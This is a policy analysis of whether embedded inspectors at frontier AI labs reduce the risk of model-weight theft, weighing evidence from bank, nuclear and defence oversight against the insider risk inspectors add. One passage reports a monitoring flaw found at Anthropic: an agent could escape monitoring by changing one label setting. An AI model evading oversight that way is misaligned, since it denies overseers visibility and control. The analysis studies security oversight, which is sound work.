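In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations (lenders specialising in home mortgages) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, only a few months after its national board approved the plan. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 lenders. The rules stayed the same, and the reasons for the move had nothing to do with the lenders' condition.

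*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared federally chartered lenders in the region with similar ones elsewhere. After the move, the lenders that had lost their supervisors put an extra 3.5 to 5 percentage points of their assets into risky property investments. By the end of 1985, the gap exceeded 7 points. These lenders also grew 15% to 21% faster than the others.

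The lenders' reported capital, their cushion against losses, improved, but the improvement came from accounting devices. The solid part of the cushion shrank by about 1 percentage point of assets. A supervisor who read only their reports could have concluded that the lenders were becoming safer.

Early in 1986, other regions sent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign. Many lenders received their first thorough examination in two or three years, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. The gap in risky investment then stopped growing. Commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, showed no similar rise in risk, so the local economy probably doesn't explain the lenders' rise.

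Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision raised the odds of failure by 30%, which corresponds to an increase in the chance of failure from about 26% to 31% over the following years. Normal supervision would therefore have cut these lenders' risk of failure by about 16%. The estimate is indirect because it combines the lenders' extra risk-taking with the effect that similar risks had on lenders in other regions. The version published in 2021, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, reaches the same broad conclusions.

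This case resembles the incentive problem at an AI lab more closely than the workplace study does. The lenders kept the profits from risky loans, while a public insurance fund covered much of the loss. Within months of the supervisors leaving, the lenders took more risk. An inspector may therefore be useful even in a year when they find nothing new, if managers would relax their controls once the inspector left.

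### Banks that get more attention than their peers

A third study examines what happens when supervisors spend more time at a bank. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts whose borders date from 1913, and each district concentrates on its own largest banks. A bank that ranks near the top of a district with few large banks therefore gets more attention than a similar bank in a district with many.

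Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, confirmed this with supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014. Top-ranked banks received more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and risk would predict. Compared with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, they had a share of bad loans about 15% to 25% lower and less variable earnings, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The researchers estimated that 20% more supervisory hours was associated with 9% to 10% lower earnings volatility.

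Nobody assigned the banks at random, and Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that a top-ranked bank might have advantages they could not measure, such as weaker local competition. The comparison also leaves out the very largest banks, which are the closest equivalent to a frontier lab, because no lower-ranked bank is similar enough to match with them. Every bank in the study had some supervision, so the result shows the effect of extra attention, which may be smaller than the effect of having any supervision.

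The researchers could not observe which actions caused the effect. They suggest that supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence against colleagues who want quick profits, and may pass on good practice from other banks. Both could happen at a lab. For example, a security chief who has asked for two years for fewer people to have access to the weights might succeed because an inspector is asking too.

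### Audits of companies that had assessed themselves

Research on security rules is closer to the problem of theft, but it rarely measures how much theft the rules prevent. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., RAND, 2025) reviews seven American regimes that require private organisations to protect dangerous sites or sensitive data, covering nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The researchers could not determine which regime produces the best security because there is too little public data on how well the organisations protect themselves.

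Audits have found that organisations often fail to follow security rules when nobody checks. The US Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own computer security. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and some were slow to deal with known software flaws. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Health care regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment for years, then audited a sample of organisations and found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' electronic records.

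Defence contractors are the most relevant group in the study, because foreign intelligence services target them for their secrets. Companies that hold classified information must follow detailed federal rules, and officials from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency visit to review their compliance. A company that fails badly can lose the clearance it needs for classified work. These officials visit rather than stay on site, and each may oversee many companies, so they are closer to auditors than to embedded inspectors.

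There is no good public estimate of how much espionage these reviews prevent, and their coverage has been patchy. The congressional audit office reported in 2018 that the agency then in charge had been unable to review about 60% of cleared facilities in 2016. Staff shortages weaken health care audits too. Mitch and colleagues note that the responsible office was at one point down to 60 investigators, while the rules apply to more than a million organisations. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies to inspect, so it could cover them all if it could hire enough people with the right skills.

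These regulators have considerable influence because they can take away a contract or licence, but they seldom do. Mitch and colleagues found that most regimes punish only serious, repeated or wilful violations and otherwise agree a plan to fix the problem. Inspectors at a lab could therefore be effective without imposing many fines, as long as managers believed they could impose them.

The study supports independent checks over self-assessment, but it doesn't measure what a permanent inspector adds to a good annual audit. Contractors that lack safeguards such as multifactor authentication are easier to steal from, but the audits did not establish how many had lost data as a result.

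### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Each operating nuclear power plant in the United States has at least two resident inspectors, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They monitor daily security operations and safety. Specialists from regional offices examine subjects such as access control and guard training in more depth.

The NRC also stages a mock attack at each plant every three years. Its inspectors walk round the site, study the guards' positions and try out attacks on a model of the plant. They then design scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. Attackers with simulated weapons and explosives try to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor. One group of guards fights the attackers while another protects the real plant.

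The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the 2025 results for power reactors and one nuclear fuel facility. Defenders performed effectively in 30 of 33 exercises and ineffectively in two, or 6%. In the remaining exercise, which the NRC rated marginal, the attackers destroyed some of their targets but not enough to cause serious damage. Defenders performed ineffectively in eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, and in no more than two in any year. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant adds temporary protection while it works on a lasting repair.

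In the 1990s, an earlier series of NRC mock attacks exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested. Inspectors don't explain all of the improvement since then, because the government also tightened security rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001, plants hired more guards, and the exercises changed. Plants also know when a mock attack is coming, since they have to arrange a second group of guards, so a low failure rate may partly reflect how well they prepare for the exercise.

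Cybersecurity inspections produce far more findings. In 2025, 26 of them at plants led to 41 findings, while 53 inspections of access control led to three. Almost all the findings at plants that year were minor. The current programme of cybersecurity inspections began in 2022, and the NRC expects the number of findings to fall as the plants' own programmes mature. If the NRC is right, inspectors find the most in areas where a company is still learning. A first inspector should therefore find many problems at frontier labs, which have grown quickly and only recently begun to prepare for attacks by states.

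The number of findings is a poor measure of security, however, because it also depends on how much the NRC inspects. The total across plants and fuel facilities fell by 48% from 2024 to 2025. The NRC attributes this partly to fewer faults in several areas and partly to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant performed badly, and later that year a lapse in government funding stopped routine security inspections for six weeks.

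The programme is also shrinking. In April 2026 the NRC approved plans to inspect plant security with about half the previous resources, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. After 2028 it intends to watch one exercise run by each plant instead of running its own. These changes follow a law and a presidential order that required the NRC to work more efficiently. The changes may remove duplication without doing harm, but they also show that a government can cut back an inspection programme whose results look good. Forecasts that inspectors will reduce theft for ten years should allow for this.

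### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and hammered on the wall. Guards inside heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work. The activists did not get into the building, but a better-equipped group would have been well placed to break in.

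Contractors ran and guarded the site, and the Energy Department kept federal staff there to oversee them. The department's inspector general later found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months and that the site had a large backlog of other security repairs. Guards had become used to false alarms. The federal staff had not corrected any of this. When the inspector general's team asked why they had let the backlog grow, officials said they could no longer intervene under a newer policy, which relied on the contractor's system for checking its own performance.

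More inspectors would have achieved little at Y-12 under that policy. The officials on site knew about the broken equipment but believed they had no authority to demand repairs. Private evaluators at AI labs are in a similar position.

A written test of the guards a few weeks later was also compromised. Federal inspectors had prepared it to check the guards' knowledge of security procedures, and one inspector found a copy in a patrol vehicle. Contractor staff had received the test in advance to check its accuracy, and it had then reached some of the people due to take it, so a high score would have been weak evidence that they knew the procedures.

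### The sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

At Peach Bottom, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not pursue a warning about a security failure far enough. In March 2007 it received a letter alleging that guards there were sleeping on duty. It passed the allegation to Exelon, the plant's owner, which investigated and reported no evidence. The NRC closed the case in August.

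One of the guards had meanwhile filmed his colleagues asleep in the room where they waited to respond to an attack. A television station obtained the video and contacted the NRC in September. The agency then sent a special inspection team, which confirmed that several guards had been inattentive more than once. Exelon ended its contract with the security firm and took over security itself. The NRC later proposed a $65,000 fine.

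The plant had resident inspectors throughout. It's understandable that they missed the sleeping guards, since a few inspectors can't watch every room on every shift. Leaving the company to investigate itself is harder to defend, because an unannounced visit to the room at night would have been a better test. Similarly, a lab might report that it had looked into a complaint about shared passwords and found nothing, but an inspector with access to the login records could check them directly.

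### Regulatory capture and false assurance

Both failures raise the possibility of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees at the public's expense. Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there later. They may also come to share its outlook after years of working alongside its staff, even if they aren't seeking personal gain. Resident inspectors are especially exposed to this second influence, which is one reason agencies rotate them between sites.

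Neither case proves capture. There is no good evidence that the officials at Y-12 or the NRC staff who handled the Peach Bottom complaint wanted to favour a company, and a restrictive policy or a heavy workload could explain what they did. But, like captured regulators, they relied on the company's own account when they should have checked it. Inspectors at a frontier lab could face stronger pressure to do the same, because pay there is much higher and the staff will often know more about the technology than the inspectors do.

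Inspections can also lead people to trust a company's security more than they should. Mitch and colleagues describe an example from the payment card industry, where companies use automated scanners to show that they meet the security standard. Researchers found that some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses could still receive certificates.

Even honest and competent inspectors can make theft more likely if their inspection gives false assurance and replaces a better check. A lab's board might cancel an expensive simulated attack because government inspectors had just given the lab a good report. Officials might let a lab keep an especially dangerous model on an ordinary network for the same reason.

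Y-12 and Peach Bottom are well known because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often resident oversight fails. The same agencies have watched dozens of sites for decades, and nobody can count the faults that managers corrected because an inspector was about to arrive. Still, the two cases show that the benefit of resident oversight can fall to about zero even with inspectors on site.

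### Why spies are harder to stop than accidents

The evidence that best isolates the inspectors' contribution is the least like espionage. The table lists it from strongest to weakest by that standard.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result | Did an outside attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Randomly inspected workplaces and similar uninspected ones | 9.4% fewer injuries | No attacker |
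| Kandrac and Schlusche | Lenders that lost their supervisors and lenders that kept them | Supervision removed about 16% of failure risk | No attacker |
| Hirtle and colleagues | Similar banks with more or less supervision | Share of bad loans 15–25% lower | No attacker |
| Mitch and colleagues | Companies' own assessments and later audits | Audits found missing safeguards | Yes, but effect on theft unknown |
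| NRC mock attacks | No comparison without inspectors | Defenders ineffective in 6% of exercises in 2025 | Only in simulation |
| Y-12 and Peach Bottom | Single failures | On-site officials did not prevent them | Intruders at Y-12 only |

Factory hazards injure people at random, so fixing a fifth of them should prevent about a fifth of the accidents if the hazards are equally dangerous. Fixing a fifth of a lab's security weaknesses should reduce the risk of theft by less, because a thief needs only one way in and can keep looking. Suppose a lab has ten weaknesses, each sufficient for a theft, and inspectors get two of them fixed. For an attacker with a 5% chance of finding each weakness, the chance of finding at least one falls from 40% to 34%, a relative reduction of 16%. For a better attacker, with a 20% chance of finding each, it falls from 89% to 83%, a relative reduction of 7%.

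Inspectors can do better than this if they prioritize defenses that every thief would have to get past. A thief has to move the weights out of the lab no matter how they got in, so a strict limit on outgoing data could block many routes at once. Inspectors do worse if they concentrate on whatever is easiest to count, because a lab that spends its time on 40 minor findings may leave a spy the one administrator account it neglected.

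In the banking studies, lenders in the Texas region took more risk when supervision lapsed and disguised the results. A lab's managers might respond to inspectors similarly, but the studies can't show how a foreign intelligence service would respond. It might give up on a better-defended lab, move to a weaker one or try to recruit the inspector.

### A reasonable range for the security gain

Government inspectors who understand computer security, can see the live systems and can require repairs can reasonably be assumed to reduce the risk of theft by about 10%. If the baseline risk is 10% a year, that is a reduction of 1 percentage point. The figure is near the bottom of the range in the three causal studies because spies, unlike accidents, adapt. It also fits the earlier example of a lab where too many people could copy the weights. There, legal power and lasting access reduced the risk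 from that one weakness by an average of 0.5 points, so two or three weaknesses of similar importance would be enough for a 1-point reduction.

The plausible gain ranges from zero to about 25%. It would be zero if inspectors saw the faults but couldn't get them fixed, as at Y-12. A gain of 25% would require a lab with several serious weaknesses that it could fix quickly, and inspectors who found most of them. A gain that large is more likely in the first year or two, and against criminal groups than against the best state services. False assurance could make security worse, but that should be uncommon if the lab keeps up its own testing.

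The private evaluators now inside AI labs probably provide much less, perhaps 1% or 2%. They mainly study how AI systems behave, and they can't order repairs. An evaluator assigned specifically to examine weight security might achieve 3% to 5%, since some labs would fix serious flaws voluntarily. No study in any industry has measured the effect of such evaluators on theft, so these lower figures are judgements.

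## Which rules on staffing, access and vetting reduce the added risk?

The most valuable rule is that inspectors never have a way to copy the weights. It removes most of the theft risk they add as individuals and barely limits what they can find, because they can test nearly every protection around the weights without access to the weights. The other rules involve harder trade-offs. A small team gives spies fewer people to recruit but checks less, and strict vetting takes months and rules out some of the best candidates. Most of the rules come from government inspection of banks, nuclear sites and other industries. Private evaluators have begun to work under some of these rules at AI labs, but nobody appears to have measured how much any rule reduces theft.

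### Team size, pay and rotation

A team can be smaller if it has less to check. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 dedicated staff for each large bank, but they had to cover everything from lending to trading. A team that checked only the security of model weights could probably manage with four people, one specialist each in access permissions, data-centre hardware, insider threats and AI agents, though it would have no cover when one of them was ill.

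A lab can also limit what each inspector knows. Only those who examine weight storage need its diagrams, and the rest can work in another part of the building. But this makes it harder to find flaws that involve two systems. Charnock and colleagues describe one from METR's first visit to Anthropic. The company monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring by changing one setting. An inspector who knew only the labelling system or only the monitoring system could easily have missed the flaw.

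Qualified people are scarce. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted an inspection team the size of a bank's, they would need 90 to 120 people in total. Teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic, would require 36. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues expect they will have to move staff from other research and testing. An agency that hired too quickly might have to accept people it would otherwise reject, and one such hire could be enough to give a spy a way in.

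Better pay would help an agency be selective in hiring. Congress already lets federal bank regulators pay more than the general government scale, and could do the same for AI inspectors. At $400,000 each, 36 inspectors would cost $14.4 million a year, which is little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend on evaluation over five years. Higher pay would also give inspectors less reason to please a lab in the hope of a job there. It would not stop someone determined to sell secrets, since a state could outbid any salary.

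Rotation reduces the risk that inspectors grow too close to the company, but it also lets more people learn the company's secrets. Over six years, a team of six would expose a lab's defences to 36 people if each stayed for one year, and to 12 if each stayed for three. Short postings also waste time, because each newcomer has to learn the lab's systems. The nuclear regulator allows a resident inspector up to seven years at one plant, but AI labs change much faster than power plants, so two or three years seems more sensible. Replacing a third of the team at a time would preserve its knowledge.

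An agency could instead leave the team in place and have colleagues from outside the lab review its findings from time to time, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. The reviewers could judge whether the team was being too lenient without learning how the lab stores its weights. But they might miss a weakness that the team never wrote down.

### On site or remote?

Wills's warning that supervisors may become a target for hackers applies most strongly to remote work, because any system that supervisors use from their own offices must accept outside logins. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills still concludes that these developers need supervision, but only where no other kind of regulation could do the job and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. A lab could apply a similar test to each remote login, and refuse it if the inspector could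 do the same check another way.

To limit the added risk, a lab can have inspectors do the deepest checks on site and let only their conclusions leave. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can be safer than giving outsiders equally deep remote access. Remote evaluators often need login details that work over the internet. If their network is poorly protected, an attacker could use those details to steal weights, remove a model's safeguards or insert a hidden way to control it. The danger is greatest when evaluators can see a model's internal activity or retrain it. On site, the lab can supply the computer, lock the room and escort the visitor.

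This is convincing for stolen logins. A thief can use a stolen remote login from anywhere, but one that works only on one machine in a guarded room is useless until the thief gets into the room. A spy would have to recruit or deceive someone with a pass, which is slower and more likely to attract attention.

On-site work gives less protection against an inspector who is already a spy, who could bring in a recording device and overhear conversations that a remote evaluator would not. The argument for on-site work also assumes that both kinds of evaluator need deep access. A remote evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model endangers the weights less than an on-site inspector does, but can learn almost nothing about how the lab protects them.

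A lab could build a replica of its systems for remote evaluators to test. Charnock and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because outsiders couldn't easily confirm that the replica matched the original, and the lab would have to update it constantly.

A lab's weights are usually in data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies and may be hundreds of miles from the headquarters where an inspector works. The inspector would read most access records over the lab's internal network and visit the data centres only for physical checks. Visits to a cloud company's data centre would need that company's consent, so the lab should arrange them before the inspectors arrive.

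### How to check the protections without copying the weights

The simplest method is to test with a dummy file, as large as the model's weights but full of random numbers. The lab stores it under the same rules as the weights, and the inspector watches what happens when someone tries to take it. If the file gets out, no real weights are lost.

| Protection | How an inspector can check it |
|---|---|
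| Few people can read the weights | View the live permissions, then watch selected staff try to open the file |
| The network blocks large transfers | Have the lab send the dummy file by a route the inspector chooses |
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | Have one administrator try to approve the dummy transfer without a colleague |
| Alarms reach the security team | Run the transfer without warning the staff on duty, and time their response |
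| The weights stay encrypted until approved software runs | Have the lab start a machine with altered software and see whether it gets the key |
| Nobody can remove a drive unnoticed | Visit the data centre with an escort and compare the drives with the inventory |

Lab staff carry out every risky step, so the inspector needs only a screen to read and the right to choose the route and time of each test.

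Forgotten copies are harder to check for. A lab might guard the main file well while an old copy sits in a researcher's storage folder. The inspector could look for it in a list showing the name and size, but not the contents, of every large file on the lab's systems. The list would give the inspector a much broader view of the company than the other checks do, and a copy split into small pieces would still escape notice. Letting the inspector search everything might reveal that copy, but a spy with the same access would find it too.

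These tests use ordinary security methods, but embedded evaluators have little experience running them. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, they knew of no embedded assessment that had done the closely related job of testing the permissions and security controls on a lab's own AI agents. A first attempt should probably use an older model's systems, where a mistake would do less harm.

### Supervised sessions, company devices and notes

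Read-only access prevents an inspector from granting a permission or starting a transfer, by accident or on purpose. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank give its inspectors read-only access to the relevant systems and workstations in a lockable room. But some flaws show up only when someone changes something, like the setting at Anthropic. A lab engineer can make the change while the inspector watches, though this takes up the engineer's time.

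Unusual access requests should need approval from two people, one at the lab and one at the inspectors' agency. An inspector recruited to steal could then not widen their access by persuading one friendly engineer. But a lab could use this procedure to stall requests. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason. Requiring a decision within a few days would make this recommendation more effective.

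Escorts make it harder for an inspector to plug in a device or wander into another team's area. States can have their own representatives accompany inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose routine access covers agreed points within declared nuclear sites. But an escort is a bad idea during interviews, because an engineer won't readily describe a weakness in front of a colleague who may tell the boss. Private interviews in a room without computers would carry little risk to the weights, although a spy could still use them to look for unhappy staff.

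Giving inspectors company-managed laptops would remove much of the risk from devices the lab can't search. Under Amodei's plan for Anthropic, evaluators get company laptops and desks. But the lab could then read the inspectors' drafts and see which problem they were pursuing. One remedy is to let only a small security team see the monitoring records, and only to check whether inspectors have opened material outside their agreed subject. Inspectors could keep their own phones for private calls to their employer, but leave them outside any room where they view sensitive material, as visitors to the most secret US intelligence facilities do.

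Keeping inspectors' notes at the lab greatly reduces what a hacker could steal from their agency. This has a precedent in American patent cases, where an expert may read the other side's source code only on a secured computer, can't take copies away, and has every visit logged. The drawbacks are that the agency's head office can't easily check the inspectors' work, and a lab might refuse to hand over the notes after a dispute. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the notes. If the agency encrypted them first, neither the lab nor the third party could read them.

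Gomez and colleagues describe another way to limit what outsiders see. The lab employs a chief auditor, who can bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access. The chief auditor could examine the full details of how weights are stored and show the specialists only what they need for a particular test. The specialists then depend on a lab employee to show them everything the test requires.

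### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's agreements with four private assessors, announced on 16 November 2026, are a good current example of scoped access, meaning access limited to agreed subjects and systems. Weight security is not the announced subject of any of the four agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records |
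| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during one large training run, with a test of monitoring to follow | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site with a handful of models, at least one of them internal |

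OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, says the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

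Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but he complains that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards the original promise.

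Some of the assessors agree that the access is narrow. Transluce says its terms do not give it access comparable to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. In September, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

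Only some of OpenAI's restrictions help to prevent theft. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides, and OpenAI reviews each person for security problems beforehand. Both measures make it harder to take anything out, and an honest assessor can still find weaknesses under them. Keeping assessors out of Slack also helps security somewhat, because a spy could use the messages to choose whom to recruit, but it can prevent assessors from discovering problems that nobody has thought to tell them about. An inspector of weight security could instead ask the lab to search for messages on specific topics, such as moving weights between data centres, and then read the results under supervision.

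The restrictions on publication do much less to prevent theft. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms protect trade secrets and may prevent errors, but they don't make the weights harder to copy. A delay before publication is more useful for security. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they become public. Security researchers who find software flaws often allow 90 days. Without such a deadline, a lab could keep an embarrassing finding secret by leaving the flaw open.

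The assessors obtained the right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work essential. Such disclosure barely reduces security, and it lets readers of a favourable report see how much the assessors were able to check.

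### Clearances, objections and cooling-off periods

A security clearance helps an agency reject people who would be easy for spies to recruit, but it is slow. In the mid-2020s a Top Secret clearance often took about eight months. At the pace of one major release every 110 days, a lab would put out two models while its inspector waited. Clearances also normally require American citizenship, which excludes many of the world's AI researchers. An agency could partly avoid the delay by hiring security specialists who already hold clearances, though few of them will know much about AI.

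Continuous checks cover what happens after hiring. American agencies have been replacing reinvestigations every five or ten years with automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. These can reveal an arrest or a sudden debt within days, but not a friendship with a foreign agent or a threat to a relative abroad. An agency depends on inspectors to disclose those themselves, so it should require them to report approaches and conference invitations, and make clear that no one will lose their job for promptly reporting a threat.

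Labs may also want to approve individual inspectors. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and states can reject individual IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A veto lets a company exclude someone it has good reason to distrust, but the company could also use it to exclude the people most likely to find problems. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said they made up about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. A lab should therefore have to give a security reason for each objection, and someone outside the company should decide whether that reason is good enough.

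Cooling-off periods deal mainly with trade secrets and favouritism. For one year after leaving, some senior American bank examiners cannot accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar wait before an evaluator joins a lab's competitor. After a year, much of what the evaluator knew would be out of date, but the wait wouldn't deter a spy, who has no need to change jobs. It would also put off good candidates who hope to work at a lab later, unless the agency paid them while they waited.

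A cooling-off period may be hard to impose on private evaluators because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from working for a competitor. For government inspectors, a federal statute can impose the cooling-off period.

### Should inspectors face stricter rules than lab employees?

Labs can't vet their own staff as thoroughly as a government vets its officials. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which some intelligence agencies rely on despite doubts about their accuracy. Anti-discrimination law also limits how far a company can reject applicants because of their nationality. Still, the Financial Times reported in June 2024 that OpenAI and Google were among companies that had increased their screening of staff and applicants because of fears about Chinese espionage.

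Employees can leave for a competitor on short notice. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under strong restrictions might in some respects be less likely than an employee to pass trade secrets to a rival. Similarly, if 200 employees can copy the weights and the inspector can't, the inspector could be less likely than an employee to leak them.

Strict vetting of inspectors achieves little if a spy can recruit a less carefully vetted engineer who has more access. Checks would make more sense if they depended on what a person can access, regardless of employer. Anyone able to copy the weights, including engineers, administrators and technicians at cloud companies, would face the most thorough vetting the law allows. An inspector who only viewed permission lists on a supervised machine could start after a lighter check that took weeks instead of months.

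## When does the security gain exceed the added risk?

Inspectors make theft less likely if getting weaknesses fixed removes more risk than the inspectors and their agency add. A small team that can't copy the weights probably reduces the overall risk at most labs. A large team with broad access probably doesn't, and inspectors sent by a rival state almost certainly don't.

The calculations below are illustrative because nobody has measured the main inputs at an AI lab. The figures for added risk come mostly from data on Americans with security clearances, and the figures for the security gain come mostly from data on government inspectors of banks and workplaces. Data on private evaluators at AI labs provide little more than realistic team sizes.

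### The headcount argument

The simplest argument for not worrying about inspectors is that they add few people. If 500 employees can already copy the weights, adding five inspectors with the same access gives a spy 505 people to try to recruit, an increase of 1%. Insiders are only one cause of theft, so the total risk rises by less than 1%. Inspectors who improve security even slightly will more than make up for this.

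The arithmetic is correct, but it treats an inspector as an average employee and ignores the agency's files. It also depends heavily on using 500 people, the top of the earlier estimate of 50 to 500.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows how much each of these assumptions matters. It uses six quantities:

- *d*, the security gain, or the fraction of baseline theft risk that inspectors remove
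- *s*, the share of baseline theft risk that comes from insiders
- *r*, the relative insider risk of one inspector
- *k*, the number of inspectors
- *N*, the number of employees who can copy the weights
- *a*, the agency-side risk as a fraction of baseline theft risk

If insiders account for a share *s* of the baseline, the average employee with access accounts for *s*/*N*. One inspector adds *r* times as much, so *k* inspectors add *s* × *r* × *k*/*N*. The agency adds *a*. Inspectors therefore lower the total risk if

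*d* > *s* × *r* × *k*/*N* + *a*

Every term is a fraction of the baseline, so the rule doesn't depend directly on whether a lab's yearly theft risk is 3% or 30%. It works best when all the risks are small.

The table gives the security gain that five inspectors must produce to offset the risk they add, assuming that insiders cause 30% of the theft risk and nothing leaks from the agency.

| Employees who can copy the weights | Inspector a tenth as risky as an employee (*r* = 0.1) | Equally risky (*r* = 1) | Ten times as risky (*r* = 10) |
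|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.075% | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 75% |

At a lab with 500 employees, the security gain from five capable government inspectors, estimated earlier at about 10%, would exceed the risk they add even if each were ten times as risky as an employee. At a lab with 20 employees, five inspectors who were each as risky as the average employee would cancel three quarters of that gain.

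The table also implies how many people the inspectors would have to get removed from the access list to offset the risk they add. Five inspectors of average risk break even if they persuade the lab to remove five employees of average risk. At a lab with 500 people on the list, that should be easy, because some of them have probably changed jobs. At a lab with 20, it would mean removing a quarter of the people who work on the weights, most of whom presumably need their access.

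The share of risk from insiders is also uncertain. If it were 60% instead of 30%, every figure in the table would double. The required gain would still be small at the 500-person lab, but it would be 15% for five inspectors of average risk at the 20-person lab.

### The agency's share

The table leaves out the agency's own risk, which doesn't shrink when the inspection team does. METR (2026) disclosed that in May attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. The attackers failed, and METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it considered the incident a near miss and spent more on security. Even a small private evaluator can attract hackers, so *a* should not be zero.

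By the earlier estimates, an agency that keeps only general conclusions adds 0.01 percentage points to a 10% baseline, so *a* is 0.1%. It rises to 2.5% if the agency keeps detailed reports on unfixed weaknesses, and to 15% if it keeps working logins to systems that hold weights. The most favourable case for the headcount argument is five inspectors of average risk among 500 employees, and adding these figures to it changes the result considerably.

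| What the agency holds | Gain needed for the inspectors | Gain needed for the agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| General conclusions | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Detailed reports on unfixed weaknesses | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Working logins | 0.3% | 15% | 15.3% |

An agency with working logins would probably make the lab less secure, even if it sent very few inspectors. An agency that kept detailed reports would make the lab more secure only if its inspectors achieved a larger security gain than the 1% or 2% expected of today's private evaluators. Those evaluators mostly study how AI systems behave, though, so they may have few detailed reports on weight security for a hacker to steal.

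Some of this risk would exist without embedded inspectors. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers send evidence about their defences against insiders to regulators confidentially, because a malicious insider could exploit the details if they were public. A regulator that already held this evidence would have much of what a hacker wanted before any inspector arrived, so only the extra material that inspectors collected should count towards *a*.

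The rule also shows how risky inspectors could be before they did more harm than good. Suppose five inspectors achieve a 10% gain and their agency keeps detailed reports. Each inspector could then be up to ten times as risky as an average employee at a lab where 200 people can copy the weights, but only as risky as an average employee at a lab where 20 people can.

### Labs that restrict access

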